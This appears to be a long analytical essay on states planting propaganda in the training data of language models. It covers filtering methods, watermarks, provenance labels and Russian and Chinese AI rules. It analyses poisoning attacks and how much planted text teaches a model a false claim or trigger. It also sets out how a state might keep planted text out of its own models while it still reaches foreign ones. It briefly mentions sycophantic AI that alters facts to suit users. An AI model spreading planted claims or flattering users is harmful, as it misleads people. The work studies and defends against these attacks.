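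Others think AI makes autocracies stronger. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that AI entrenches the Chinese government, whose spending on political control then stimulates further innovation. They call this an "AI-tocracy". Their finding is hard to reconcile with a general claim that repression ruins AI. It conflicts less with the other Yang's claim, since a facial recognition system doesn't need data on people's honest opinions.

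The essay that popularised the phrase "authoritarian data problem" finds that "autocracies have the advantage", according to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's *Margaret E. Roberts* page. The reason given is that autocracies collect valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has distorted.

Chinese models are also very good. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and other tasks. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, asked Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship, whether censorship makes the models worse. Both thought the models perform very well on most non-political tasks. Problems arise when politics comes up unexpectedly. Pan once asked DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section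 of the Great Wall, and the app deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Pan added that nobody knows how common such failures are.

Censorship probably caused at least the deleted conversation, so these anecdotes are weak evidence about the effects of planted text, but they do suggest where to look for damage. Propaganda is unlikely to make a model worse at programming, but it could lead the model to give an official wrong answers about what protesters are angry about or whether a neighbouring country would resist an invasion.

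Even a better AI model might not help that official's government much. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model of dictatorship in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and describes disasters in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the leader. A leader who ignores well-informed subordinates could also ignore an accurate chatbot. Accurate data also wouldn't remove the problem described in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). A government that uses AI to identify threats must choose how suspicious the system should be. A system that flags people too readily angers the innocent ones, while one that is too cautious misses real opponents.

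### Governments' attitudes to their own planted text

No government is publicly known to have treated its own planted text as a contaminant in its AI systems. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes the closest example, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. The article called for action against AI that changes facts to suit its users' biases, because this could endanger military operations. So at least some people in the PLA want accurate answers even when they are unwelcome. But the article attributes the problem to the models' tendency to flatter users, not to Chinese propaganda. A government that did filter out its own planted text would have good reason to keep quiet about it, since announcing it would mean admitting that it had planted the text.

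Clearer evidence comes from before AI. The CIA's rule about warning analysts of its black propaganda shows that it thought the propaganda could mislead them. Ralph McGehee, a former CIA officer, cited a 1965 operation to fake evidence of arms shipments to the Viet Cong as an example of propaganda that could get into the agency's own files. The agency took less care with Congress. Crewdson reported that during the Vietnam War the CIA financed a glossy magazine in Saigon that went to the office of every senator and representative, the people who voted on the war's funding.

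### Harm to citizens and to allies

A state can benefit from answers that harm its citizens. A Russian who asks Alice about Bucha and gets the official story has been deceived, and might, for example, enlist partly because of it. This harm isn't blowback if the story came from domestic media.

The same is true of users in other countries. CNAS warns that the spread of Chinese models embeds party ideology in foreign systems and gives Beijing leverage over countries that depend on the models. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from a European centre that studies hybrid threats, warns that the AI tools used by Chinese and Russian influence networks promote a distorted worldview because of their training data. In both cases, the propaganda harms foreigners and may benefit the state behind it.

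Disinformation that reaches an ally's AI models could help or harm the state that planted it. If a Chinese model repeats a planted Russian story that Ukraine's army is about to collapse, an analyst in Beijing might overestimate Russia's chances. That could help Moscow for a while by giving China more reason to keep supporting it. But it would harm Russia if Chinese officials discovered the source and stopped trusting what Russia told them, or if they gave Moscow bad advice based on the planted story.

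## Filtering training data by source

To keep planted text out of a model, a developer has to recognise it among billions of pages. A Russian company trying to stop its country's propaganda from coming back into its models would use the same filters as a Latvian company trying to keep that propaganda out. The most detailed public example comes from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, which built TildeOpen, an open-weight model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers removed Russian propaganda from the model's training data.

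### The available filters

The simplest filter is a list of web domains whose pages the developer discards. It takes almost no computing power, because the software only has to check each page's address, and it removes everything a listed site has published, including false stories that no fact-checker has examined. It misses new sites and copies on other sites. These copies can make up most of the state's material, since only 12% of the state-coordinated documents that Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news domains. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, and the filter removes a listed site's accurate articles along with the false ones.

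A classifier is a small model that scores each document for its subject or style. It ignores the address, so it can catch a laundered copy on an innocent local newspaper's site. But a false report of a battle can have the same subject and style as a true one. Even a good classifier also makes many mistakes when planted text is rare. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is planted, and that the classifier catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million documents, it would remove

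1,000 × 90% = 900 planted documents

999,000 × 1% = 9,990 honest ones,

or about 11 honest documents for every planted one.

Matching against known texts is more precise. Waight and colleagues searched documents for five-word runs shared with articles already known to be state-coordinated. This finds a copy wherever it appears, but only if someone has collected the original, and Waight and colleagues used a collection of more than 700,000 articles. A developer could start a collection with little effort by keeping the pages it blocks by address and comparing everything else with them. Translations would still get through, and the filter might remove legitimate articles that quote a state text at length.

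Deduplication compares the training data with itself, so it needs no list of bad sources. Tilde used a program called Onion, which also works with runs of five words. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its runs have already appeared elsewhere. A paragraph of 20 words has 16 overlapping runs, and changing one word in the middle breaks five of them:

one word changed: 11 ÷ 16 ≈ 69% already seen, so Onion marks the paragraph

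two words changed, well apart: 6 ÷ 16 ≈ 38% already seen, so the paragraph stays.

A propagandist can defeat deduplication by rewriting about a tenth of the words. Also, when hundreds of newspapers carry a reliable news agency's report, deduplication thins it out as much as it does propaganda.

Signed records of origin would let publishers identify their own work. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A publisher attaches a record of who made a file and how they edited it, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the file since it was signed. In principle, this could distinguish a real *Le Monde* article from one of Doppelgänger's imitations. However, publishers use C2PA mainly for images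 and video, and software that extracts plain text from web pages usually discards the records. Most of the web is unsigned, so a missing signature isn't suspicious. A valid signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the text is true, and RT could sign its articles too. For now, C2PA is more useful for confirming trusted sources than for finding planted text.

### TildeOpen

TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens. Most of its data came from public web collections, including CulturaX, where Waight and colleagues found Chinese state texts, and FineWeb 2, where Li and colleagues found millions of pages of Russian state media. DFRLab worries that smaller developers are the most likely to rely on public data and the least likely to filter it properly, but Tilde filtered its data heavily.

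Bergmanis and colleagues first examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language. They then removed blacklisted domains in every language, including the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They regard this removal as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets in 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban when RT France challenged it. A ban on distributing content may not cover training a model on it, but complying places little burden on a developer.

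When the team looked at the Russian text that remained, it still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. The blacklists had not been enough. The researchers then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model's final data contained 77.5 billion different Russian tokens, so if the deleted documents were of average length, the step removed roughly

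77.5 billion × 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 4 billion tokens.

They don't report how much the blacklists removed. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 1.0% of Russian pages in FineWeb 2. The topic filter removed about five times that share, even though the blacklists had already taken out some of the state outlets. Much of what it deleted was presumably ordinary writing by Russians about politics and history.

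Tilde justifies such a broad filter by arguing that Russian law has distorted the whole discussion. Publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 effectively criminalises any public statement about LGBT rights that departs from the state's position. Russian text on these subjects is one-sided because people can't safely publish the other side. Tilde didn't filter other languages by topic, reasoning that their media allow a range of views.

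TildeOpen's topic filter can miss propaganda in languages other than Russian and remove independent reporting in Russian. The model also supports Serbian, and Li and colleagues found that state media supply 7.0% of the pages in Latin-script Serbian, with 95.5% of those state media pages coming from outlets under government editorial control. The Pravda network also publishes in dozens of languages, so a German copy of one of its articles on an unlisted site would not have gone through the topic filter. In Russian, clustering by vocabulary can't separate supporters of the war from its critics, so an article by Meduza about the shelling of a Ukrainian city would probably have been removed along with one by TASS.

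Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural material, for instance from forums, and that some propaganda probably remains in the data and could appear in the model's answers. They haven't tested the model for political bias, partly because the usual tests are in English and based on American culture, and "Europeans are not Americans". They also didn't run an ablation, in which researchers train a second copy without one step to see what that step contributed. Training TildeOpen once took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, so a second full run wasn't feasible. The project is good evidence that a fairly small company can filter its data this way, but nobody knows whether the filter changed any of the model's answers. Anyone could begin to find out by training the model to answer questions and then testing it on the Estonian benchmark of Kremlin narratives.

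To test how much the model had memorised, Tilde gave it the first halves of 965 training documents. The model rarely reproduced the rest, but it partly reproduced a long Estonian medical text. That text had appeared three times in the Estonian data, twice in a collection of translated sentences, and again in other languages. Deduplication had missed these repetitions, and it could also miss them when a network publishes the same article in eleven languages.

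### Experiments that measured the effect

Large AI companies have mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but as of August 2025 none had published precisely what it removed or how well this worked, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien's team ran the kind of comparison Tilde could not afford, though on a different subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep some of them from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

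The first filter was a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest version deleted the rest, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final one. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept almost half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

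The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to questions about dangerous biology one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in other subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. This could matter for inherited weights, because a company that builds on a filtered model would not easily add back what the original developer had filtered out.

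Removing individual words can work better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They marked the medical tokens in each document and either stopped the model from learning to predict them or replaced them with a blank. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. A mediocre classifier could still work if it was set to remove more text, though this also removed more harmless material.

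Token filtering is a promising answer to the problem of propaganda in comment sections, which Graf and colleagues raised, because it could delete a planted comment and keep the newspaper article above it. But the filter would first have to identify the comment as propaganda, which is much harder than identifying medical vocabulary.

In both experiments the researchers wanted the model to know nothing about a subject, so they could delete true and false statements alike. A developer who filters text about the war in Ukraine usually wants the model to know what happened there. A word such as "pathogen" helps identify text about dangerous biology, but no word reliably separates a false account of Bucha from a true one.

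O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. On this view, a developer might be able to remove an invented phone call between Zelenskyy and the Belgian prime minister, because few pages mention it. General sympathy for the Kremlin's account of the war is more like a tendency, and it can come from millions of documents, many of which contain no false statements. Nobody has tested this distinction on political text, but it seems right to measure the two cases separately.

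A model may also learn from the small amount of disinformation that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A model might similarly learn a planted claim from quotations in otherwise honest articles.

Some knowledge of propaganda may be useful to a model. Earlier researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, and O'Brien and colleagues' tests of such models gave similarly disappointing results. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where their filtered models were better at learning to refuse medical questions. But a model can refuse a medical question without knowing any medicine. It can better explain why the story about American laboratories in Ukraine is false if it was trained on fact-checks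 of that story, and a filter that removes the whole subject would delete those too.

Filtering the training data doesn't protect a chatbot from false claims it finds by searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot with clean training data could likewise repeat a planted claim from a search result.

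### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Waight and colleagues call the texts they study "state-coordinated" rather than "propaganda" because people use the latter word to discredit media they oppose. "State-coordinated" describes where a text came from and leaves open whether it is false. A developer filtering training data can't avoid that judgement as easily, because it has to delete the text or keep it.

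Tilde left part of the filtering decision to the EU and Latvia's regulator, but it chose which topics to remove. Chinese companies also follow their government's rules, which, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, require them to restrict politically sensitive content. The same software could do both tasks. An important difference is that RT France could challenge the European ban in court, although it lost. A Russian developer using Moscow's lists would presumably delete Meduza and keep TASS.

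Using an independent database doesn't settle the matter. State Media Monitor, which Li and colleagues used, has counted USAGM's outlets as controlled only since 2025. Of the 15.7 million English pages from American state and public media, 58.3% now count as controlled:

15.7 million × 58.3% ≈ 9.2 million pages.

A developer who removed every controlled outlet from the English data would therefore delete more American pages than the 8.26 million Russian ones. Under the previous year's ratings, the developer would have kept all the American pages. The filter would also remove Al Jazeera, which the database classes as controlled because of its ties to Qatar's government. The "controlled" label reasonably describes who runs these outlets, but it is a poor substitute for judging whether their reporting is accurate.

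### Publishers that block crawlers

Publishers also filter training data, by blocking crawlers from saving their pages. In 2016 the controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from about 40% to about 60%, because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones stayed about the same. The share later rose to 93% because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers.

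The percentages imply a steep fall. For every 100 controlled pages there were

40 ÷ 60 × 100 ≈ 67 independent pages before the change

7 ÷ 93 × 100 ≈ 8 independent pages after it.

A developer can respond by deleting the controlled pages, but that doesn't bring the independent ones back. State and public media were only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so deleting the controlled outlets would leave

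0.19% × 7% ≈ 0.013%.

The figures don't include private newspapers, so they understate how much independent journalism remains. But those newspapers block crawlers too. A large company can pay publishers for their articles, while a small one that depends on Common Crawl probably can't.

### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer could also keep the text and tell the model its source. The usual method is to put the page's web address at the start of each training document. The model could then learn what RT claims about Ukraine and that the claims come from RT. This would preserve the accurate information in state media and might help the model attribute claims, as Claude did when it attributed the capture of Volnoye to Russia's defence ministry.

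There is fairly good evidence that models use such labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without them did after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also found that addresses made training more efficient, but that topic labels worked about equally well. Its topics were quite specific, such as "Technology leader biography", which may explain the disagreement. One suggested explanation for the benefit is that the model learns to give more weight to useful sources. Another is that the labels only help it organise its training text, in which case it might never learn that some sources are unreliable.

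Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages generated by fixed rules. Models trained with labels did better when the prompt was long, but when it was short they were worse at working out what kind of text it was. This could be a problem for chatbots, because many people ask them short questions without mentioning a source.

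None of these experiments tested whether a label stops a model from accepting a false claim, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Slocum and colleagues put a neutral tag at the start of each document that taught a false claim. The model then brought up the claim less often in unrelated conversations, but it believed the claim about as firmly as before. Marking the documents as false weakened the model's belief only in the most blatantly implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that met conflicting claims favoured either the more frequent one or the one from a source that looked trustworthy. A planted article that a respectable local newspaper has copied would be labelled with the newspaper's address, so labelling could make the model more likely to believe it.

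An attacker might also change the labels themselves. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) considers this danger for fact-checking systems that attach reliability ratings to search results. It proposes training the model on each claim twice, once with the original ratings and once with the high and low ratings swapped, and rewarding it for reaching the same verdict both times. The ratings can still affect how confident the model is and whether it searches for more evidence.

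## Whether a state can keep its own planted text out of friendly models

A Russian company could use all of Tilde's filters and also ask the people who planted the text for help. With that help, it might manage friendly-data separation, keeping planted text out of home and allied models while leaving it where foreign models can pick it up. This looks feasible for the original sites and for chatbots that search the web. Copies on other sites are much harder to remove, and sharing the planters' information with more developers makes it more likely to reach the targets too.

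### What the planter knows

A state that plants text has a complete list of its own sites. This is only a small advantage for the Pravda network, because investigators have already published most of the addresses. The list would be more useful for CopyCop, because some of its fake sites are presumably still undiscovered.

The state that planted the text also has the originals, including any it has since deleted or rewritten, which an outsider would miss. A full collection can help catch paraphrased copies. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored up to 15 million passages written by a language model, had another model paraphrase some of them, and searched the store for the passage closest in meaning. This caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrases and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages. At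 that error rate, checking a billion human-written web pages would produce 10 million false alarms.

Publication times are less useful. A page that was online before the planted article can't be a copy of it, so the planter's records could keep some pages from being wrongly deleted. But an archive records when a crawler saved a page, which may be weeks after the page appeared. Most of the Pravda network's stories are also copies themselves, so an earlier version usually exists.

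Finally, a state that plants false claims knows which ones it made up, while fact-checkers have to work that out. A friendly developer could use that knowledge to train a model to reject those claims, or to block them with an output filter. According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, Russian companies already rely on such filters because the list of forbidden subjects changes faster than anyone can retrain a model. It gives the example of a banned novel that Alice evidently has information about but won't discuss. But anyone can notice such a refusal, and if Alice declined to discuss an obscure scandal in Armenia, an investigator might wonder whether Russia had invented it.

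### Hidden marks

The planter could also put a statistical watermark in its text. In the best-known design, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a secret key and the preceding token determine a "green" part of the vocabulary at each step. The model slightly favours green tokens as it writes. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

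z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green each time. Suppose γ is one half and 260 of an article's 400 tokens are green:

z = (260 − 200) ÷ √100 = 6.

In theory, unmarked text would score this high by chance about once in a billion documents, though the real rate is somewhat higher because ordinary text repeats itself. Matching by meaning produces far more false matches. The mark also remains in word-for-word copies, so it can identify planted text on an innocent newspaper's site, which a list of web addresses would miss.

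Paraphrasing weakens the mark. Because z grows only with the square root of the length, a text that loses half of its surplus green tokens must be four times as long for the detector to reach the same z. Kirchenbauer's team had people rewrite marked passages in a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). The detector still found the mark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Many news items, and nearly all Telegram posts, are shorter than that.

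Translation does more damage to watermarks. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, had a model write watermarked answers in one language and then translated them into another. The detector's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.95 to 0.67. A watermark designed to survive translation raised it to 0.88, still much too low for picking rare documents out of a billion. The Pravda network's operators could watermark their own translations, but not those made by other people.

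A model also has to add the mark as it writes, so the Pravda network's operators would have to run every article they copy through a model first. CopyCop already writes with versions of Llama and could add a mark more easily, though nothing suggests that it does.

A state that watermarked its planted text might at least be able to detect whether its own models had trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favors. They could detect this preference with high confidence when only 5% of the text used in fine-tuning, a short late stage of training, was watermarked. But the English Pravda site contributes only one page in 50,000 to a crawl, and nobody knows whether the preference would be detectable at that level. Detecting it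 also wouldn't remove the planted text's influence from the model.

### Why a shared secret may leak

Any marker or list that lets a friendly developer recognise planted text would also let a targeted developer recognise it. If OpenAI or Google obtained the state's own list, they could filter out more of the text than they can with anything investigators have compiled, and the campaign would lose much of its audience in a day.

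The risk grows with the number of developers. Let q be the chance that a given developer leaks the secret in a year. If n developers hold it for t years and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ.

Suppose q, the chance that one developer leaks it within a year, is 5%, an invented figure. With ten developers, the chance of at least one leak is 40% within a year and 79% within three.

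A state could watermark its planted text so that friendly developers can filter it out, but cryptography can only partly keep the watermark secret. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a watermark can be invisible to anyone without the key. Every friendly developer who filters with it still needs the key or access to someone who has it. Simpler watermarks can be worked out from the text itself. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes an attack that, for less than $50, learns enough of a watermark's rules from a model's output to forge or remove the mark more than 80% of the time. A network that publishes thousands of marked articles a day gives investigators a very large sample, if they think to look for a mark. Anyone who could forge the mark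 could also add it to honest articles, which friendly developers would then delete.

The state could keep the list secret and give developers a cleaned archive instead. But anyone with that archive could compare it with the public Common Crawl, and a site missing entirely would stand out.

A state's list of its planted sites would be most useful for filtering the ones nobody has discovered, but those are also the riskiest to disclose. Developers can filter well-known sites without the state's help. The risk is manageable if the state wants to protect a single trusted laboratory. Protecting allies is harder, since Russia would have to tell Chinese companies about covert sites, possibly including some written for Chinese readers. The CIA's warning to American newspapers about its European news services went to only a few people, and it still ended up in *The New York Times*.

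### A worked example

Suppose that a billion documents include 100,000 that carry planted text. All the inputs here are illustrative, although 12% is the share that Waight and colleagues found on known domains in their Chinese data. The developer has a perfect list of sites, then uses matching that catches 90% of what remains and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent documents:

100,000 × 12% = 12,000 removed by the list, leaving 88,000

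88,000 × 90% = 79,200 removed by matching, leaving 8,800

1 billion × 0.1% = 1 million innocent documents deleted.

Even if a developer loses only one innocent document in a thousand, the loss can be much larger on some subjects. The lost documents were flagged because they resemble planted text, so many of them will be about the same subjects as that text. If half of the million lost documents concern the war in Ukraine, and the archive has two million documents on the war, the developer loses a quarter of them.

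Whether 8,800 surviving documents matter depends on how many claims they cover. If they were spread evenly over 100 claims, each claim would have 88 documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to teach a model even a simple trigger. With only ten claims, each would have 880, close to the roughly 1,000 articles' worth of text that Zhang and colleagues used for each false comparison. Real surviving documents wouldn't be spread evenly, because translations and rewrites are the hardest to match, and popular stories get translated and rewritten the most.

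The example also suggests that the secret list of sites helps surprisingly little. An outsider who knew only half of the sites would remove 6,000 documents in the first step, and the same matching would then leave 9,400 documents instead of 8,800. The originals matter much more. If the outsider also had fewer of them and could match only 60% of the copies, almost 38,000 documents would remain.

### Contractors and laboratories

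The people who plant Russia's disinformation don't work for the companies that build Russian models. To filter it out, Sber and Yandex would need lists of it from TigerWeb and at least two intelligence services, and intelligence services don't readily share their covert assets even with each other.

A list of material to exclude would also have to arrive in time. The web text in the best-documented version of GigaChat ends in 2023, so a list that arrived in 2024 could have helped only with a later model. Somebody would have to ask for the list, too, but the Russian officials who have complained in public about chatbots wanted more of the official line in the answers.

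Rules that Russia's digital ministry drafted in November 2026 could open a channel between AI developers and the security agencies. Developers who want official status for a model would apply to the ministry, which would send their documents to the agencies for approval, according to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). The agencies' reviewers might know, or be able to find out, which websites are Russian fronts, but no reported provision of the draft requires them to check what a model was trained on.

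### Russia's rules for sovereign models

A state could restrict its models to approved sources instead of trying to recognise planted text. Russia came close to proposing this in March 2026, when the digital ministry published a draft law that provided for "sovereign" and "national" models. According to *Закон об ИИ в России*, a guide to the draft by the law firm BGP Litigation, both kinds had to be developed entirely in Russia, using training datasets that Russian citizens and companies had put together there.

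The draft did not make clear whether the data itself also had to be Russian. T-invariant read it as a rule only about where developers assemble the dataset, since a scientific model would be useless without foreign papers. Many companies feared the stricter reading. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) describes a consultation with more than 150 experts, in which Rosneft complained about the shortage of Russian-language data. Three business associations added that no existing Russian model would qualify, because every model used foreign components and open datasets.

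The government sided with the companies. It cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and removed the requirement to train only on data of Russian origin, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026).

That requirement would have been a poor defence against blowback anyway. Under T-invariant's reading, a developer could have downloaded Common Crawl in Moscow and carried on as before. The stricter version would have had the advantage of excluding copies of planted text on foreign sites, but it would also have excluded the foreign reporting that contradicts them. RT and the Pravda network's Russian-language pages would have stayed in because they are of Russian origin.

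The State Duma passed the shorter bill on 8 July (AEB's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ*, 2026), and it became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July (AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026). The law took effect on 1 September, but its provisions on sovereign and national models start only on 1 March 2027 (Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI*, 2026). As of early December 2026, therefore, no model can hold either status.

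Under the law, a Russian company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use openly licensed foreign components. A ministry official gave GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one, according to the government newspaper Российская газета's *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Neither definition restricts where the training text comes from. The law also makes the open web a more attractive source, because developers of both kinds of model may train on freely accessible works without infringing copyright. The reproducibility rule might help a little, since a company that can repeat its training must keep good records of the data and could later search them for planted text.

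The draft rules would also let developers use ready-made government datasets and request others, except for personal data and secrets. This might ease the shortage that Rosneft described, but a model can't learn much about what happened in Bucha from government registers.

The proposed test for official status would examine only a model's answers. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would question each model through an unrestricted connection and check whether its answers conform to Russian law and "traditional values". The institute would compare the answers with reference material, partly with the help of other AI models. The developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and size, but the report mentions no inspection of the training data.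 A model that had absorbed the false claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre from planted text would presumably pass. The test could catch a planted claim that contradicts the official line if a question covered it.

Vladimir Putin has said he worries that a model trained on "foreign values" will quietly pass them on to Russians. That is a reason to control what comes in from abroad, but it does not address Russia's own text coming back. Ukraine Crisis Media Center nevertheless sees a "mirror construction", in which Russia closes off its own AI while contaminating everyone else's. This may describe the Kremlin's ambitions correctly, but the law it passed does not close off the training data.

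The law could make blowback more harmful, however. The government may limit certain users, such as operators of state information systems, to sovereign or national models (Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026)). Officials who now use foreign models to avoid the weaknesses of Russian ones would lose that option. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko insists that the law bans nothing, according to Фещук's *Зампред Григоренко* (2026) for the state broadcaster Vesti.

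### China's rules on data sources

Chinese rules require companies to check their training data. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company must assess each source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". Reviewers must also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the 5% limit and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators have used these requirements when deciding which public chatbots to register.

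False and harmful information is among the things reviewers should reject, so in principle the rules cover planted text. In practice a Chinese reviewer is unlikely to reject an article that Beijing's own media wrote for foreigners. Russian text might fare worse, if anyone recognised it, but the limits are too loose to keep much out. Suppose that reviewers treated every state-coordinated document as unacceptable and found them at the rate that Waight and colleagues measured in Chinese web text:

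4,000 × 1.64% ≈ 66 documents.

The rules allow 160, so the corpus would pass. Rarer text would probably escape notice altogether. If one document in 10,000 is planted, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains none is

0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

Another rule may be more effective, though unintentionally. The 2024 document bars companies from training on information that Chinese law requires to be blocked. Beijing blocks X and Facebook, where Chinese influence operations have posted heavily, so a company that applied the rule to whole platforms would exclude those posts, while foreign developers could still collect them. No other published rule comes as close to keeping a state's planted text out of its own models, and this one requires no secret list. But it wouldn't cover planted text on sites accessible in China, and it would also exclude honest discussion on the blocked platforms, including the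 uncensored posts that improved accuracy in Yang's experiment.

### How feasible separation is for each route

A state can feasibly keep at least the sites it runs out of what friendly models retrieve. Russia has only a couple of large operators to inform. Outsiders could eventually notice that Alice never cites a particular site, but only if they already suspected that site. Blocking may not achieve much, though, since GDI's exclusion list had no clear effect on Claude's answers.

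Removing the original sites from training data is also feasible and takes little effort, but it works only for models not yet trained. A single laboratory that the state controls, such as Sber's, could do it with little risk of a leak. The benefit is small if most of the text has already spread elsewhere, as in the worked example.

Separation mostly fails with laundered copies. A laboratory with all the originals could remove many direct copies and some paraphrases, but it would also remove honest articles on the same subjects. It would catch far fewer translations. Watermarks could reduce the number of honest articles lost, but only for text that a model wrote, and only while the key stayed secret. Trying to protect developers in several countries this way would probably protect the targets as well.

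Filtering out a list of covert sites doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and most of the Russian industry builds on models already trained abroad. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests from which Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded that the phone company MTS and the retailer Wildberries, like Yandex and T-Bank, had built their models on Alibaba's Qwen, leaving GigaChat as the exception. The draft rules would require the developer of a national model to be able to retrain it freely. Retraining might weaken a planted claim, but the developer couldn't be sure that the claim was gone. Russia could give Alibaba its list of covert sites, but would have to rely on Alibaba to filter them out. Otherwise a company has to train its own model from scratch, and according to Yandex's documentation, starting from Qwen's weights cut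 training time by an order of magnitude. Yandex seems to have trained its newest model from scratch, so the largest companies can evidently afford to. They would still have to filter the web text themselves and avoid distilling from foreign models.
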